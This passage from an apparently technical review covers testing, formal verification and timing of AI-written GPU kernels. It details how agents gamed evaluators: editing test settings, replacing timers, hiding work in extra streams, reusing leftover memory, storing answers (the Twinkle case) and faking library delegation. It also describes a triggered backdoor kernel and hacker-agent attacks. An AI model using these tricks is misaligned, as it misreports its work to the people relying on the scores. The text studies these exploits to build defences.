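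No single tolerance works for every input. For one normalisation kernel, Shi found that correct versions needed a tolerance of 0.00625 on ordinary random numbers but 0.125 on rows of nearly degenerate values. A tolerance loose enough for the second group would miss many faults in the first. Developers who meet false alarms tend to loosen the test. Shi estimates that developers of 11 kernel libraries loosened tolerances about 2.5 times as often as they tightened them. A test in vLLM, a program for running language models, missed a bug that read from the wrong place in memory, partly because it allowed differences of 0.5 and partly because it examined only a small part of the output.

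Shi's alternative calculates a separate error limit for each output number. The tester marks in the reference where the kernel rounds and to which format, and the software calculates how far those roundings could move the result for that input. In the main experiments, the method raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs on each of two GPUs and caught 116 of 124 planted faults, compared with 59 to 83 for four fixed tolerances. In a separate comparison on 53 faults, it caught 50, while the best of 400 tuned settings with a false-alarm rate of at most 1% caught 31. The method needs an accurate description of the kernel's rounding steps, which takes work to write and may not exist for a kernel that an agent has just produced.

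Unusual test values can also raise false alarms. Li and colleagues' broadest set of tests flagged 7 of the 16 correct kernels in Sarkar's extended set, all on numbers near the format's maximum. They could not tell from the saved records whether these were real faults.

Mistakes in the evaluator can also make a correct kernel look wrong. Agarwal and colleagues at first forgot to reset the random seed before building the second program, so the two programs had different weights. Three correct convolution kernels then appeared to have errors of 140%. They caught four of the ten measurement mistakes they list by running a known-good kernel through the whole evaluation.

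### What passing a test leaves open

Passing a test validates only the code that ran. Li and colleagues describe a submission that defined a custom kernel for an image-recognition network but never called it, using ordinary PyTorch operations instead. The submission passed all 24 of its scored tests, but when the team called the custom kernel directly, it returned an array of the wrong shape.

The comparison can also miss side effects. Another submission computed ReLU by overwriting its input, which the reference leaves intact. A check that compares only the returned values would miss this change, and if the test inputs are all non-negative, overwriting them changes nothing, so even a check of the input array would pass. A program that later reused an array containing negative numbers would get wrong data.

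Some faults depend on timing. In Martínez and Sorensen's softmax experiments, one kernel passed even though it lacked a barrier, an instruction that makes threads wait for each other. Without a barrier, the answer can be right or wrong depending on which thread finishes first, and that may change between runs or chips. NVIDIA's race detector flagged this kernel, but the detector covers only shared memory. It also reported races in NVIDIA's own matrix multiplication kernels, though those reports may be false alarms.

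Random testing is weakest against a kernel designed to cheat. Martínez and Sorensen describe a kernel that could compute softmax normally but run other code when it finds particular hidden values in its input. Suppose the trigger is one 32-bit pattern in the first number and all patterns are equally likely. Then $p=2^{-32}$, and the kernel would have about a 99.98% chance of passing a million independent tests. Martínez and Sorensen argue that AI-written kernels should come with formal proofs, which can cover every possible input.

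## Proving that an optimised kernel is equivalent

Two programs are equivalent if they give the same output on every permitted input. If $D$ is the set of permitted inputs, a kernel $k$ is equivalent to its reference $r$ when

$$k(x)=r(x)\quad\text{for every }x\in D.$$

A test checks this equation only on the inputs the evaluator runs, while a proof covers all of $D$, including any rare input that triggers hidden code.

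Whether an optimised kernel is equivalent to the reference depends on which inputs the user permits and what counts as output. In Anthropic's accelerator test, a kernel that loads the root once for all 256 inputs is equivalent only if every input starts at the root. A kernel that skips the last position update is equivalent if the output is just the final numbers, but not if the output also includes the final positions.

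### What a computer can decide

No algorithm can decide for every kernel whether it is equivalent to its reference. A kernel that runs an arbitrary program $P$ and then returns the reference's output is equivalent to the reference exactly when $P$ stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops.

Straight-line code has no loops or jumps, so it always stops. If it works on integers of a fixed width, it also has a finite number of inputs, and a computer could in principle try them all. At a billion inputs per second, checking a function of one 32-bit number takes about four seconds, but checking a function of two takes about 585 years.

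An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can often prove that two programs are equivalent without trying every input. It searches for an input on which they differ, and the proof is complete if it shows that none exists. PyPy (2024), a fast implementation of Python, uses the solver Z3 to check its compiler's simplification rules. The check represents machine integers as bitvectors, which are fixed-length sequences of bits, so overflow works as it does on a chip.

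Solvers can still be too slow. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the number of bits. Many quick checks can also take a long time in total. A talk from LLVM (2026), a compiler project, describes a rewriting rule with three adjustable integer widths. Checking all 262,144 combinations takes 18.5 hours, or about a quarter of a second each.

### Which parts of Anthropic's kernel a solver could handle

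Anthropic's test uses 32-bit integers and fixes the height of the tree and the number of rounds. A programmer can therefore write the whole kernel as straight-line code, so its equivalence is decidable. But if the 256 starting numbers and 2,047 tree nodes can each take any 32-bit value, there are $2^{73{,}696}$ possible inputs.

The hash is the easiest part to prove equivalent. It depends on a single 32-bit number, so a computer can prove that a shortened version matches the original six stages by comparing them on all 4.3 billion inputs. A solver could also check the selection trees. At level 3, for example, it would have to show that the selections return the right node for each of the eight possible positions.

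Memory lookups are harder because each address depends on the result of the previous hash. By the bottom level, an input could be at any of 1,024 nodes, and its number has gone through ten hashes. A solver would probably fail to prove all 16 rounds equivalent in a single query, because the hash mixes bits in a way that leaves little to simplify.

A more promising approach is to prove the hash correct once and then treat it as an unknown function $H$ in both programs. The solver would only have to show that both apply $H$ to the same numbers. One of the algebraic shortcuts complicates this by leaving the constant $C$ out of the final hash stage. The optimised kernel then holds $v\oplus C$ where the reference holds $v$, so the proof has to carry that relationship from one round to the next. A person or an agent would have to supply the relationship, but the solver could then check each round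 separately.

### Superoptimisers

Programmers combined fast tests with slower proofs long before language models wrote code. Massalin's *Superoptimizer* (1987) describes a program that looks for the shortest sequence of instructions that computes a given function. The program tries every sequence up to a certain length, and a quick probabilistic test makes this search practical. Cox (2008), in an article also called *Superoptimizer*, notes that a sequence that passes the test is usually correct but not guaranteed to be, and that a person can check it by analysis.

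One of Massalin's examples finds the sign of a 16-bit number in three instructions. The number starts in register ax and the answer ends up in dx.

| Instruction | Effect | Positive | Zero | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cwd | Fills dx with copies of the sign bit | dx = 0 | dx = 0 | dx = −1 |
| neg ax | Negates the number and sets the carry to 1 unless it was zero | carry = 1 | carry = 0 | carry = 1 |
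| adc dx, dx | Adds dx to itself, plus the carry | dx = 1 | dx = 0 | dx = −1 |

The three columns cover every possible input, so the table proves that the sequence is correct.

STOKE, a superoptimiser from 2013, makes random changes to loop-free code and scores each version by its estimated speed and by how many output bits are wrong on a set of tests. According to *Stochastic program optimization* (2017), a summary of the work, a solver-based check managed fewer than 1,000 evaluations per second, which was too slow for the search. STOKE therefore uses tests during the search and a solver to verify the result at the end. A kernel agent could do the same, proving equivalence only for the kernel it submits.

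### Writing kernels with their proofs

Martínez and Sorensen's study of KernelBench's tests led them to call for formal proofs. They had coding agents write kernels in Kuiper, a language whose programs include their own specifications and compile to CUDA, NVIDIA's GPU programming language.

In a simple Kuiper kernel that multiplies matrices $A$ and $B$, each thread computes one number, in row $i$ and column $j$ of the result. The code includes three statements for the verifier:

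1. The precondition gives each thread permission to read $A$ and $B$, and sole permission to write its own output cell.
2. The loop invariant gives the value of the running sum after $l$ steps:

$$s_l=\sum_{t<l}A_{it}B_{tj}.$$

3. The postcondition requires the cell to hold the sum of all the products.

The verifier checks that the invariant is true at the start, when the sum is zero, and that each pass through the loop keeps it true. It then checks that the invariant implies the postcondition when the loop ends. Only one thread may write to each cell, so threads can't overwrite each other's results. The same proof works for different number formats and memory layouts.

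The agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7, produced verified kernels for all 100 problems in KernelBench's Level 1. They first wrote and tested each kernel, then added the specification and proof. The number of specifications that require exact floating-point results is 14 in the paper's text but 22 in its appendix. The others require the kernel to approximate the ideal result but set no limit on the error.

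Most of the effort went into the shared building blocks, which people helped to design. Once these existed, a new kernel took about 60 to 150 lines. A person reviewed every kernel. Early on, the agents produced fake solutions, such as wrappers that called PyTorch. A few proofs about which parts of the GPU can access which data are still missing, and the small pieces of code that connect the kernels to the benchmark are unverified.

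The agents' kernels are "not yet competitive" with hand-tuned CUDA, but the proofs don't slow them down, because they add no work when the program runs. *Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) reports that programs written in the Kuiper language match the performance of handwritten CUDA and compete with NVIDIA's matrix library. The agents were told to put correctness first, and they have not yet shown that they can write Kuiper kernels that are both verified and fast.

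### Checking ordinary GPU kernels

Other systems check kernels written in ordinary GPU languages. Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, present Volta, which runs the reference and the optimised kernel on symbols instead of numbers. Each output becomes a formula, and Volta checks whether the two formulas are equal. For a softmax of two numbers, a simple kernel and one that first subtracts the maximum $M$ give

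$$\frac{e^{x_1}}{e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{e^{x_1-M}}{e^{x_1-M}+e^{x_2-M}}.$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the second fraction by $e^M$ gives the first. The team proved that an algorithm can decide whether such equalities hold for a class of formulas built from polynomials and exponentials. Z3, a general-purpose solver, could not settle the equalities for the FlashAttention kernels.

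Each of Volta's checks took less than three minutes. One verified an AI-written convolution that ran about 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch, so a fast kernel can also be proved equivalent. However, Volta compares only the first block of threads in each kernel, so its result holds only if the other blocks behave the same way. It also requires every memory address to be known in advance, so it cannot check Anthropic's kernel.

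Biberstein, Devietti and Naik (2026), in *The Output-Space Hypothesis*, present Dirigo, a tool that checks one output number at a time, for all possible inputs. They applied it to 6,988 AI-written kernels that had passed KernelBench's Level 2 tests and found that 600 (8.6%) were faulty. Of these, 374 broke the rules of GPU programming, for example by letting threads interfere with each other, and may still give correct answers on some chips. The other 226 computed the wrong function, and for each one Dirigo produced an input that exposed the error.

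One of these kernels left out half of a sum. On ordinary test inputs, the sum was so negative that the next operation, GELU, mapped both the correct and the incorrect value to nearly zero. In 400,000 simulated outputs, the largest error was 0.0005, well within the tolerance of 0.01.

A fault usually affects many outputs, so Dirigo found 97.3% of the faulty kernels within two minutes. Proving a kernel correct takes longer because the tool has to check every output. It proved 1,646 kernels correct, but the team estimates that some others would take up to seven years.

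*LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses agents to write proofs for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Lean rejects a proof that contains a mistake, so an agent's error can't lead to a false certificate. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all five fused kernels in the experiment, reading an average of 107 million tokens per kernel. GLM 5.3 proved 10 of 12 simpler ones but used about 315 million. Because proofs take so many tokens, it makes sense to prove only a few finished kernels.

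The team also made 42 altered versions of verified kernels, each with a single error, and LARK rejected them all. It verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used libraries. In the tenth, one thread reads a number that another may be writing, which LARK's rules forbid even though the thread discards the number and the output is unaffected. Other kernels failed verification only because the agent ran out of budget, so the lack of a proof is not evidence that a kernel is wrong.

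### Real numbers or floating-point numbers

Volta, Dirigo and LARK avoid rounding problems by treating floating-point values as real numbers, for which the order of a sum doesn't matter. Kuiper's approximate specifications do much the same.

A proof of this kind can't detect rounding errors or overflow. It could therefore accept GPT-5.5's faulty variance kernel, whose formula is algebraically correct.

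Researchers could try to prove a limit on the rounding error. Driscoll and colleagues object that the worst-case error is huge for contrived inputs and is a poor guide to the error on normal ones. Zhang, Nie and colleagues sensibly combine their proofs, which cover the algorithm for every input, with ordinary numerical tests, which sample its rounding errors.

*Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (Browne, Lee and Salvi, 2026) proves equality for actual 32-bit floating-point values. Its method caught a ReLU kernel that returned negative zero where the reference returns positive zero, and a softmax kernel that ignored undefined values instead of passing them on. However, the specification fixes the order of each sum, which excludes many of the reorderings that make kernels fast. The proof also leaves functions such as the exponential undefined and assumes that both programs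 compute them identically.

On 30 KernelBench problems, Claude Opus 5 proved equivalence for all 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra for 18. These proofs cover a sequential translation of each kernel, so a separate tool has to check that the parallel version is safe. Only 22 of Opus 5's kernels and 11 of GPT-5.6 Terra's passed both checks.

### What remains on trust

A proof shows only that a kernel meets its specification. An agent could get a wrong kernel accepted by writing a specification that requires the output to have the right size but not the right values, or by using a command that tells the verifier to skip a step. Martínez and Sorensen scan for such commands and have a person review the specifications, which are shorter than the kernels and often reusable. Before the agent starts work, LARK fixes the statement to be proved. This protects better against a weak specification, but people still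 have to check that the statement describes the intended task.

The user also has to trust the verifier, the compiler and the model of the chip. Martínez and Sorensen reply that all kernels share these parts, so experts can examine them once instead of reviewing each new kernel. LARK can work directly on PTX, the low-level language to which CUDA compiles, so the user has one fewer compiler to trust. But its model of each PTX instruction is based on definitions written by people and tests on random numbers, so even a formal proof relies partly on testing.

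Proving a kernel correct doesn't show how fast it is, so an evaluator still has to time a verified kernel as carefully as any other. In LARK's experiments, the PTX and CUDA versions of a matrix-vector multiplication had the same specification, but the PTX version was 1.8 times as fast.

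## Gains from interfering with the evaluator

On 21 January 2026, shortly after releasing its accelerator test, Anthropic added a warning to the repository that every solution below 1,300 cycles received on the first day was invalid. In each case, a language model had modified the tests to make the problem easier.

Evaluator interference raises a kernel's score without speeding up the computation. The code can alter the tests, do its work outside the timed interval, return results saved from an earlier run, or pass the work to an existing library while appearing to use a new kernel. Unlike a wrong kernel that passes its tests, an interfering kernel may give correct output on every input, so a stricter comparison with the reference won't necessarily expose it.

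### Altered tests in Anthropic's challenge

In Anthropic's example of an altered test, the simulator's code supports several cores, but the released version sets the number to one. A model finds the multicore support and writes a kernel that uses it, but the kernel runs no faster. The model then traces the problem to the setting and raises the number, as if correcting a bug. If four cores shared the 256 inputs equally, a kernel that needs 2,000 cycles on one core would finish in about 500, although the code would be no more efficient.

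The limit was deliberate. The warm-up exercise in Hume's first version of the test was to spread the work over several cores. He removed this exercise from the second version because Claude had already solved it and because it slowed candidates down without revealing much about their ability.

The core-count change is only weak evidence that a model meant to cheat. A model that expects a speedup, doesn't get one, and removes the cause is doing ordinary debugging, and a setting of one core in a program written for several can look like an oversight. Hume's first version included a bug that candidates had to find and fix. The evidence of intent would be stronger if a model changed the setting after someone had told it to leave the tests alone, or if its reasoning showed that it knew the limit was intentional. The score is invalid either way, because it applies to a different machine.

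The repository may have made the mistake easier to make. About half an hour before adding the warning, Anthropic replaced a symbolic link (a pointer to another file) in the tests folder with a "frozen" copy of the problem file. If the link pointed to the editable simulator, a model that raised the core count there would also have changed the machine used for scoring, without editing anything in the tests folder.

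Anthropic now recommends telling agents not to change the tests, and it asks entrants to run two commands before they submit. One lists any differences between their tests folder and the original, and the other runs the official tests and prints the cycle count. These checks protect honest entrants from changes they haven't noticed, but they only work if entrants run them and report the result truthfully.

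A score below 1,300 cycles soon stopped being a useful warning sign. *I tried Anthropic's Performance Takehome* presented a kernel of 1,218 cycles on 9 February, 19 days after the warning, and the leaderboard's lowest listed model score is now 999. A threshold alone cannot show whether a score is valid, because altered tests can also give a poor kernel an unremarkable score, such as 1,400.

### How the community leaderboard runs submissions

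Paradigm's leaderboard validates each submission in two phases rather than relying on entrants to check their own tests. In the first, the submitted Python program runs in a sandbox and outputs a list of instructions for the simulated machine. The judge converts this list to plain data and checks that every instruction uses an approved slot type. In the second, Paradigm's own copy of the simulator executes the instructions. The submitted Python never runs during scoring, so it can't change the core count, the cycle counter or the expected answers.

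The nine fresh random seeds prevent what Paradigm calls "seed-fishing". If entrants knew the test numbers in advance, a kernel could write out stored answers without doing the hashing. A kernel whose running time depends on its data could also benefit from a lucky draw. If it ran unusually fast on 10% of inputs and each attempt used one random test, an entrant could expect an unusually good score after about ten attempts. Paradigm counts the slowest of nine runs, so all nine inputs would have to be fast ones, which has a probability of $0.1^9$, or one in a billion.

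These rules cannot stop a kernel from exploiting a fault in the simulator, so Paradigm also reserves the right to reject solutions that exploit the harness. The rules still allow kernels fitted to the test's fixed tree height and number of rounds, which is specialisation rather than interference.

### Work moved outside the timed interval

GPU benchmarks are harder to protect because the submitted code often runs in the same process as the timer. *SOL-ExecBench* describes several ways NVIDIA's agents exploited this. The last row of the table comes from *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026).

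| What the submission does | Fix |
|---|---|
| Starts the computation in a background thread | Monitor the number of threads |
| Sends work to a GPU queue that the timer does not cover | Forbid extra queues, and wait for the whole GPU to finish |
| Replaces the timing function with one that reports a shorter time | Check that the function's memory address has not changed |
| Returns a placeholder that computes the answer only when the checker reads it | Accept only ordinary arrays that already hold their values |
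| Slows down the reference, which raises the measured speedup | Run the reference and the submission in separate processes |

A GPU takes work from queues called streams. It executes the work in each stream in order, but it can run several streams at once. A timer that places its start and end markers in one stream can therefore stop before work in another has finished. The output may still be ready by the time the checker reads it.

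*SOL-ExecBench* reports a case where this happened without any obvious attempt to deceive. A submission used a CUDA graph, which records a sequence of GPU operations so that the program can replay them with little overhead. The library that launched the kernel had not received the right stream, so the kernel ran once during recording but never became part of the graph. That run filled in the correct output, and each timed replay then did nothing. A programmer could make the same mistake. An agent that keeps whichever version scores best would keep the faulty one, whether or not it understood why the time had fallen.

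Some fixes also restrict legitimate code. SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams even though its baseline may use them, so some good kernels may be unable to match the baseline. NVIDIA's team accepts this because large kernels for language models usually gain little from multiple streams. Gao and colleagues restrict multiple streams on Huawei's chips because the profiler cannot yet record every stream reliably in all software versions.

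Reading the source code doesn't always reveal interference. Some submissions to SOL-ExecBench stored machine code as text and loaded it at run time, so a reviewer had no readable source to inspect. Gao and colleagues leave such precompiled code to manual review.

*RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each kernel in the software that serves a language model, rather than timing it alone. It measures how long the model takes to produce its first token and each later one, and checks the model's accuracy. Moving work to another stream gains little here, because the model needs the result before it can continue. However, a real improvement to one small kernel may barely change the total time.

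### Results left in memory

The best-known early case of evaluator interference in this field involved the Tokyo company Sakana AI. In February 2025 it announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an agent system that it said could write kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch operations. Outside programmers tested the published kernels within days, and one measured a threefold slowdown where Sakana had reported a large speedup. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Its researchers published a more robust evaluation method later that year.

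*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) explains how leftover memory can defeat a correctness check. The evaluator runs the reference and then frees the GPU memory that held its output, without erasing the contents. If the submission then allocates an output array without clearing it, the array may occupy the same memory and already contain the correct answer. A kernel that writes nothing, or only part of its output, can then pass. Keeping the reference's output allocated until the check ends prevents the submission from reusing that memory.

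A submission can also save its own answers. In July 2026, Twinkle, an AI agent that works for the programmer Matt Suiche, wrote *The 1.2 ms Eigensolver That Never Ran*. It describes how Twinkle briefly took first place in a contest run by GPU MODE, an online community of GPU programmers.

The task was to find the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of large batches of symmetric matrices on a B200 GPU. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. For a matrix $A$, the submission returns the eigenvectors as the columns of $Q$ and the eigenvalues as a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. The checker tests in 64-bit arithmetic that

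$$AQ=Q\Lambda,\qquad A=Q\Lambda Q^T,\qquad Q^TQ=I.$$

The score is the geometric mean time over 13 workloads, which range from 20 matrices with 32 rows to 8 matrices with 2,048 rows. The largest batch has 640 matrices with 512 rows.

| Entry | Time (ms) |
|---|---|
| Twinkle's submission with stored answers | 1.203 |
| Second place at the time | 7.100 |
| Leader on 13 July 2026, after the removal of Twinkle's entry | 6.598 |
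| Twinkle's fastest solver without stored answers | 29.932 |
| Suiche's remaining entry, in 27th place | 39.976 |

Twinkle had spent days on genuine improvements before it tried storing answers. Its fastest real solver took about 25 times as long as the entry that briefly led. The interference worked as follows:

1. The evaluator generated a fixed set of matrices for each workload.
2. Before starting the timer, it ran the submission on copies of these matrices and checked the output. The submission solved them properly and saved the answers.
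3. The evaluator cleared the GPU's cache. This did not affect the saved answers, which were in the GPU's main memory.
4. It started the timer and passed the same matrices to the same running program. The submission recognised them from a sample of their numbers and returned the saved answers.
5. The evaluator checked the output again, and it passed because the saved answers were correct.

Most of the 1.203 milliseconds went on recognising the input. The largest batch takes up about 671 million bytes, and a B200 can read that much and write the same amount of output in about 0.17 milliseconds, so a comparison with the chip's memory speed would not have exposed the problem. An evaluator would have needed a good estimate of the minimum arithmetic required to see that 1.203 milliseconds was too fast.

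The account is detailed, and an image of the leaderboard supports its main figure, but it is weaker evidence about motive. Twinkle writes that Suiche asked how the score came about, and that the two of them treated it as an exploit and did not claim a breakthrough. A language model can write a convincing explanation of its own behaviour that does not match the actual cause. The account does not identify who removed the entry.

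Twinkle recommends using a new matrix for every timed call, one that the submission has never seen. Keeping the matrices secret is not enough if the evaluator repeats them, because the submission can solve each one on the first timed call and save the answer. Over 50 timed calls with the same secret matrix, a submission with these two speeds would average

$$\frac{29.932+49\times1.203}{50}\approx1.78\text{ ms}.$$

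Some existing defences would miss this method. SOL-ExecBench uses fresh memory addresses to stop a submission from looking up saved answers by address, but Twinkle's submission looked at the numbers themselves. To catch saved answers of this kind, NVIDIA's team relies on a language model that reads the code. Gao and colleagues built an optional second trial with fresh, slightly altered inputs, but their default leaderboard run leaves it out.

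### When reuse is legitimate

Twinkle's genuine solver also keeps some things between calls. It sets up NVIDIA's solver library once and reserves working memory once for each matrix size. This saves users time on any new matrix of the same size, whereas saved answers help only when the same matrix comes back.

Some services receive the same request repeatedly, and saving answers is good engineering for them. Twinkle argues that 1.203 milliseconds would be a fair measurement of a repeated request, and that a benchmark that allows saved answers should publish separate times for new and repeated inputs. The contest was meant to compare solvers that did the computation during the timed call, so ranking a lookup against them was misleading.

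The submission would have been unsafe even for a service with many repeated requests. It identified each batch by its shape and 256 of its numbers, while the largest batch contains about 168 million. Two different batches with the same shape and the same 256 numbers would have received the same answer. The contest never tested for this because it used only a small, fixed set of batches.

### Delegation to existing libraries

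Many benchmarks require a new kernel, but agents sometimes call an existing one and add code that makes the submission look original. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (Tehrani, Emara and colleagues, 2026) reports six versions of this, found while training GPT-5 to write kernels at the company Makora. The team's first defence starts from the program's entry point, follows every name the code refers to, and rejects the submission unless it finds at least one custom kernel.

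| What the submission does | Does the name check catch it? |
|---|---|
| Calls the PyTorch operation and has no custom kernel | Yes |
| Defines a custom kernel but never refers to it | Yes |
| Calls PyTorch, then uses a custom kernel to copy the result | No |
| Uses custom kernels only to add zero or multiply by one | No |
| Runs a custom kernel and ignores its output | No |
| Puts the custom kernel in a branch that never runs | No |

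The check analyses the code without running it, so it cannot determine whether a kernel does useful work. Tehrani and colleagues therefore use GPT-5 as a judge to look for the other patterns. They are also training GPT-5 to write the kernels, so the judge and the kernel writer may miss the same tricks. Zhang and colleagues reduced this risk by using judges from two companies, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, though GPT-5.5 was also one of the models they evaluated.

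*Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* applies similar checks before compiling a kernel. It rejects code that has no CUDA kernel, leaves all the work to a high-level library, or changes its input arrays. The agent's prompt also discourages these shortcuts, but the team does not rely on it to prevent them.

Delegating the work to an existing library, such as NVIDIA's, differs from the other forms of interference because the speedup can be real. A user who only wants a faster program then has no reason to object. But the score is misleading if it is supposed to measure how well an agent writes kernels. Using that score in training would also reward the agent for avoiding the skill it is meant to learn.

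Benchmarks differ in how much they let submissions rely on existing code. GPU MODE's contest accepted an entry from Suiche, whose agent built its solver around NVIDIA's eigenvalue routine. Gao and colleagues do not let submissions pass the task to an existing implementation of the same operation. They credit speed only if they can attribute the measured work to the submitted kernel, and they can set up their scoring machines so that a program cannot silently use a preinstalled implementation.

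### How often agents interfere

NVIDIA collected its data on interference while using agents to write baselines for SOL-ExecBench. Automatic checks and a language-model judge rejected 589 of about 4,060 submissions (14.5%).

| Reason for rejection | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Computed at a lower precision than required | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced timing functions | 134 | 3.3% |
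| Hid work in another stream | 100 | 2.5% |
| Returned saved output | 67 | 1.6% |
| Other reasons | 29 | 0.7% |

Computing at lower precision, the largest category, does not change the tests, the timer or retained state, so it is not interference. It is closer to wrong code that passes a loose tolerance. NVIDIA allows lower precision if the output meets a tight tolerance. Excluding this category leaves 330 submissions, or about 8.1%.

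The true rate could be higher or lower than 8.1%. If the checks caught only half of all interference and never flagged legitimate code, the rate would be about 16%. If they flagged some legitimate code, it could be lower. Estimating either error would require experts to examine a random sample that included accepted submissions. The figures also count submissions, not agents, so an agent that tried the same trick 20 times would count 20 times. NVIDIA's baselines have protection beyond the automatic checks, because people review every kernel before the team adopts it.

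*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* reports a much higher figure, with 73.8% of KernelBench optimisations improving the public score without improving results on held-out tasks. This figure includes code that overfits the public tasks without interfering with the evaluator, so it is not an estimate of interference. Across the experiments, the share rose from 26.4% after 10 optimisation steps to 57.8% after 100. Asking agents to criticise their own work reduced it by 17 to 19 percentage points in some KernelBench experiments, but did not reduce it consistently on a second benchmark.

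### KernelGuard

The largest dataset on interference comes from live competitions on *KernelBot*, an open platform where people and agents submit GPU kernels. The evaluation code is public, so entrants can study it for weaknesses. Baslak, Schultheis and colleagues, in *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard*, added three defences to the platform:

- Fixed rules search the code for known tricks.
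- A speed check rejects results that are physically impossible, with a cautious limit to avoid rejecting good kernels.
- A language model with tools looks for new exploits, and the team turns its most confident findings into fixed rules that are cheap to run.

Three competitions for AMD chips received 182,798 submissions over 32 days. Hacks made up 3.45% of submissions (4,889 of 141,800) before the team installed KernelGuard and 0.37% (152 of 40,998) afterwards.

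The comparison cannot show how much of the drop KernelGuard caused. No similar competition ran without it over the same period, and entrants may behave differently as a contest goes on. A few people or agents could also have raised the earlier rate by submitting the same hack many times, and later stopped.

Undetected hacks are a bigger problem for this design, because a defence can also lead entrants to use tricks that are harder to find. At the old rate, the second period would have contained about 1,410 hacks. If about 1,260 hacks went undetected, the true rate did not fall. Nothing suggests that so many did, but the counts alone cannot rule it out.

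The developers have released the rule-based part as a free tool, *KernelGuard*. It has a default setting and a stricter one for "higher-recall" review, which should catch more hacks. Catching more hacks usually means raising more false alarms. Because the tool is public, an agent can run it on its own code before submitting. That could help the agent avoid breaking a rule by accident or find a version of an exploit that the rules miss.

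### Hacker-fixer loops

KernelGuard looks for hacks in submissions as they arrive. Zhong and colleagues try to find weaknesses before anyone else can use them. Their method has three roles:

1. A "hacker" agent tries to get a high score without doing the task.
2. A "fixer" agent changes the evaluator to block the exploit.
3. A "solver" attempts the task honestly, and the system keeps the change only if the honest solution still passes.

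The team ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 Level 1 problems, with Gemini 3 Flash as both hacker and fixer. The hacker could read the evaluator's code, and fixers working on different problems shared their changes. The team then tested the evaluator on one problem, multiplying two square matrices, using attacks from stronger models that could not see its code. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each devised 49 attacks. The team also prompted Gemini 3.1 Pro to carry out 15 publicly reported exploits, which produced another 133 attacks.

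| Evaluator | Gemini's own attacks that succeeded | Opus's own attacks that succeeded | Known exploits that succeeded (Gemini) | Honest kernels accepted (Gemini / Opus) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76% | 61% | 62% | 98% / 90% |
| Final version from the loop | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Final version after relaxing two defences | 0% | 0% | 0% | 98% / 92% |

The loop's final evaluator rejected every legitimate kernel. To save computing time, the team had used KernelBench's reference solution as the solver instead of a language model. This solution never calls the standard PyTorch function for loading custom CUDA code, so it still passed when a fixer blocked that function. The team later noticed the problem and had the fixer relax two defences, which restored the acceptance rate without letting any of the attacks through.

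The 0% figures come from a narrow test. It used a single problem, though this is less limiting because all Level 1 problems share the same evaluator. With no successes in 49 attacks, the true success rate for similar attacks could be as high as about 6%. An attack counted as successful only if the reported speedup was at least 12. The team chose this threshold to avoid counting kernels that used less precise arithmetic, but a hack with a false speedup of 5 would then count as a failure.

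The attackers also had no chance to adapt, because Zhong and colleagues collected the attacks once and tested the same kernels against every version of the evaluator. The final version blocks those attacks, but a model that could try again after each rejection might find others. The loop's own hacker, which could read the code, was still finding new exploits when the team stopped after 14 rounds.

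One of those exploits made the reference do extra work before each timed run, for a reported speedup of 93,862 times. The loop's hacker succeeded with it twice, while a hacker without access to the code never found it in 49 attempts. In a version of the experiment where the loop's hacker could not read the code and the fixers did not share changes, Opus's success rate stayed at 61%.

The method worked less well on Terminal Bench, a set of varied command-line tasks. On 77 of these tasks, the success rate of Gemini's own attacks fell from 39% to 17%, and the share of honest solutions accepted fell from 76% to 65%. KernelBench is easier to protect this way because its problems share one evaluator, so a fix found on one problem can protect the others.

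## Specialising code to the benchmark's fixed settings

A kernel that only multiplies matrices with 4,096 rows can leave out the code for handling leftover rows, which may make it faster. Unlike evaluator interference, this specialisation speeds up the actual computation at the benchmark's settings.

Specialisation is legitimate when the claim made for a kernel is limited to the conditions under which the kernel works as claimed. For example, if a kernel is twice as fast as PyTorch on matrices with 4,096 rows but slow or wrong at other sizes, it is misleading to call it "twice as fast as PyTorch at matrix multiplication" without stating the row count.

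### Known sizes in ordinary kernel engineering

Compilers routinely specialise code to known sizes, and kernel engineers do the same by hand. Zhang and colleagues, who deliberately keep array sizes fixed in KernelBench-Verified, defend such specialisation with the example of a kernel that GPT-5.5 wrote for a chain of six operations on images with 64 channels. Its main loop is fixed in the code at 64 passes, so the compiler can write them all out one after another and keep the intermediate values in registers, the chip's fastest storage. If the compiler did not know the loop's length, it could not write out the passes this way and might have to move some values to slower memory. The kernel ran 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch.

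Both of the team's language-model judges flagged this kernel as a hack because it would silently ignore any channels beyond 64. They also flagged a vision model's kernel whose loops stop at 128, which is the width KernelBench uses but below the reference program's default of 512. Zhang and colleagues overruled the judges in both cases.

That decision fits KernelBench's aim of producing specialised kernels. But neither kernel could safely replace the PyTorch code in general, because a larger size would give wrong numbers without warning. A check that raises an error at unsupported sizes would make the condition explicit and add almost no runtime.

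Zhang and colleagues allow kernels to exploit sizes but not values, so they reject the ReLU kernel that relies on every input being non-negative. But some facts about values are part of the task. In a triangular matrix, all entries on one side of the diagonal are zero, and a good kernel skips them. The team keeps these zeros when it alters the test inputs. By contrast, the ReLU inputs are non-negative only because of the random number generator the benchmark uses.

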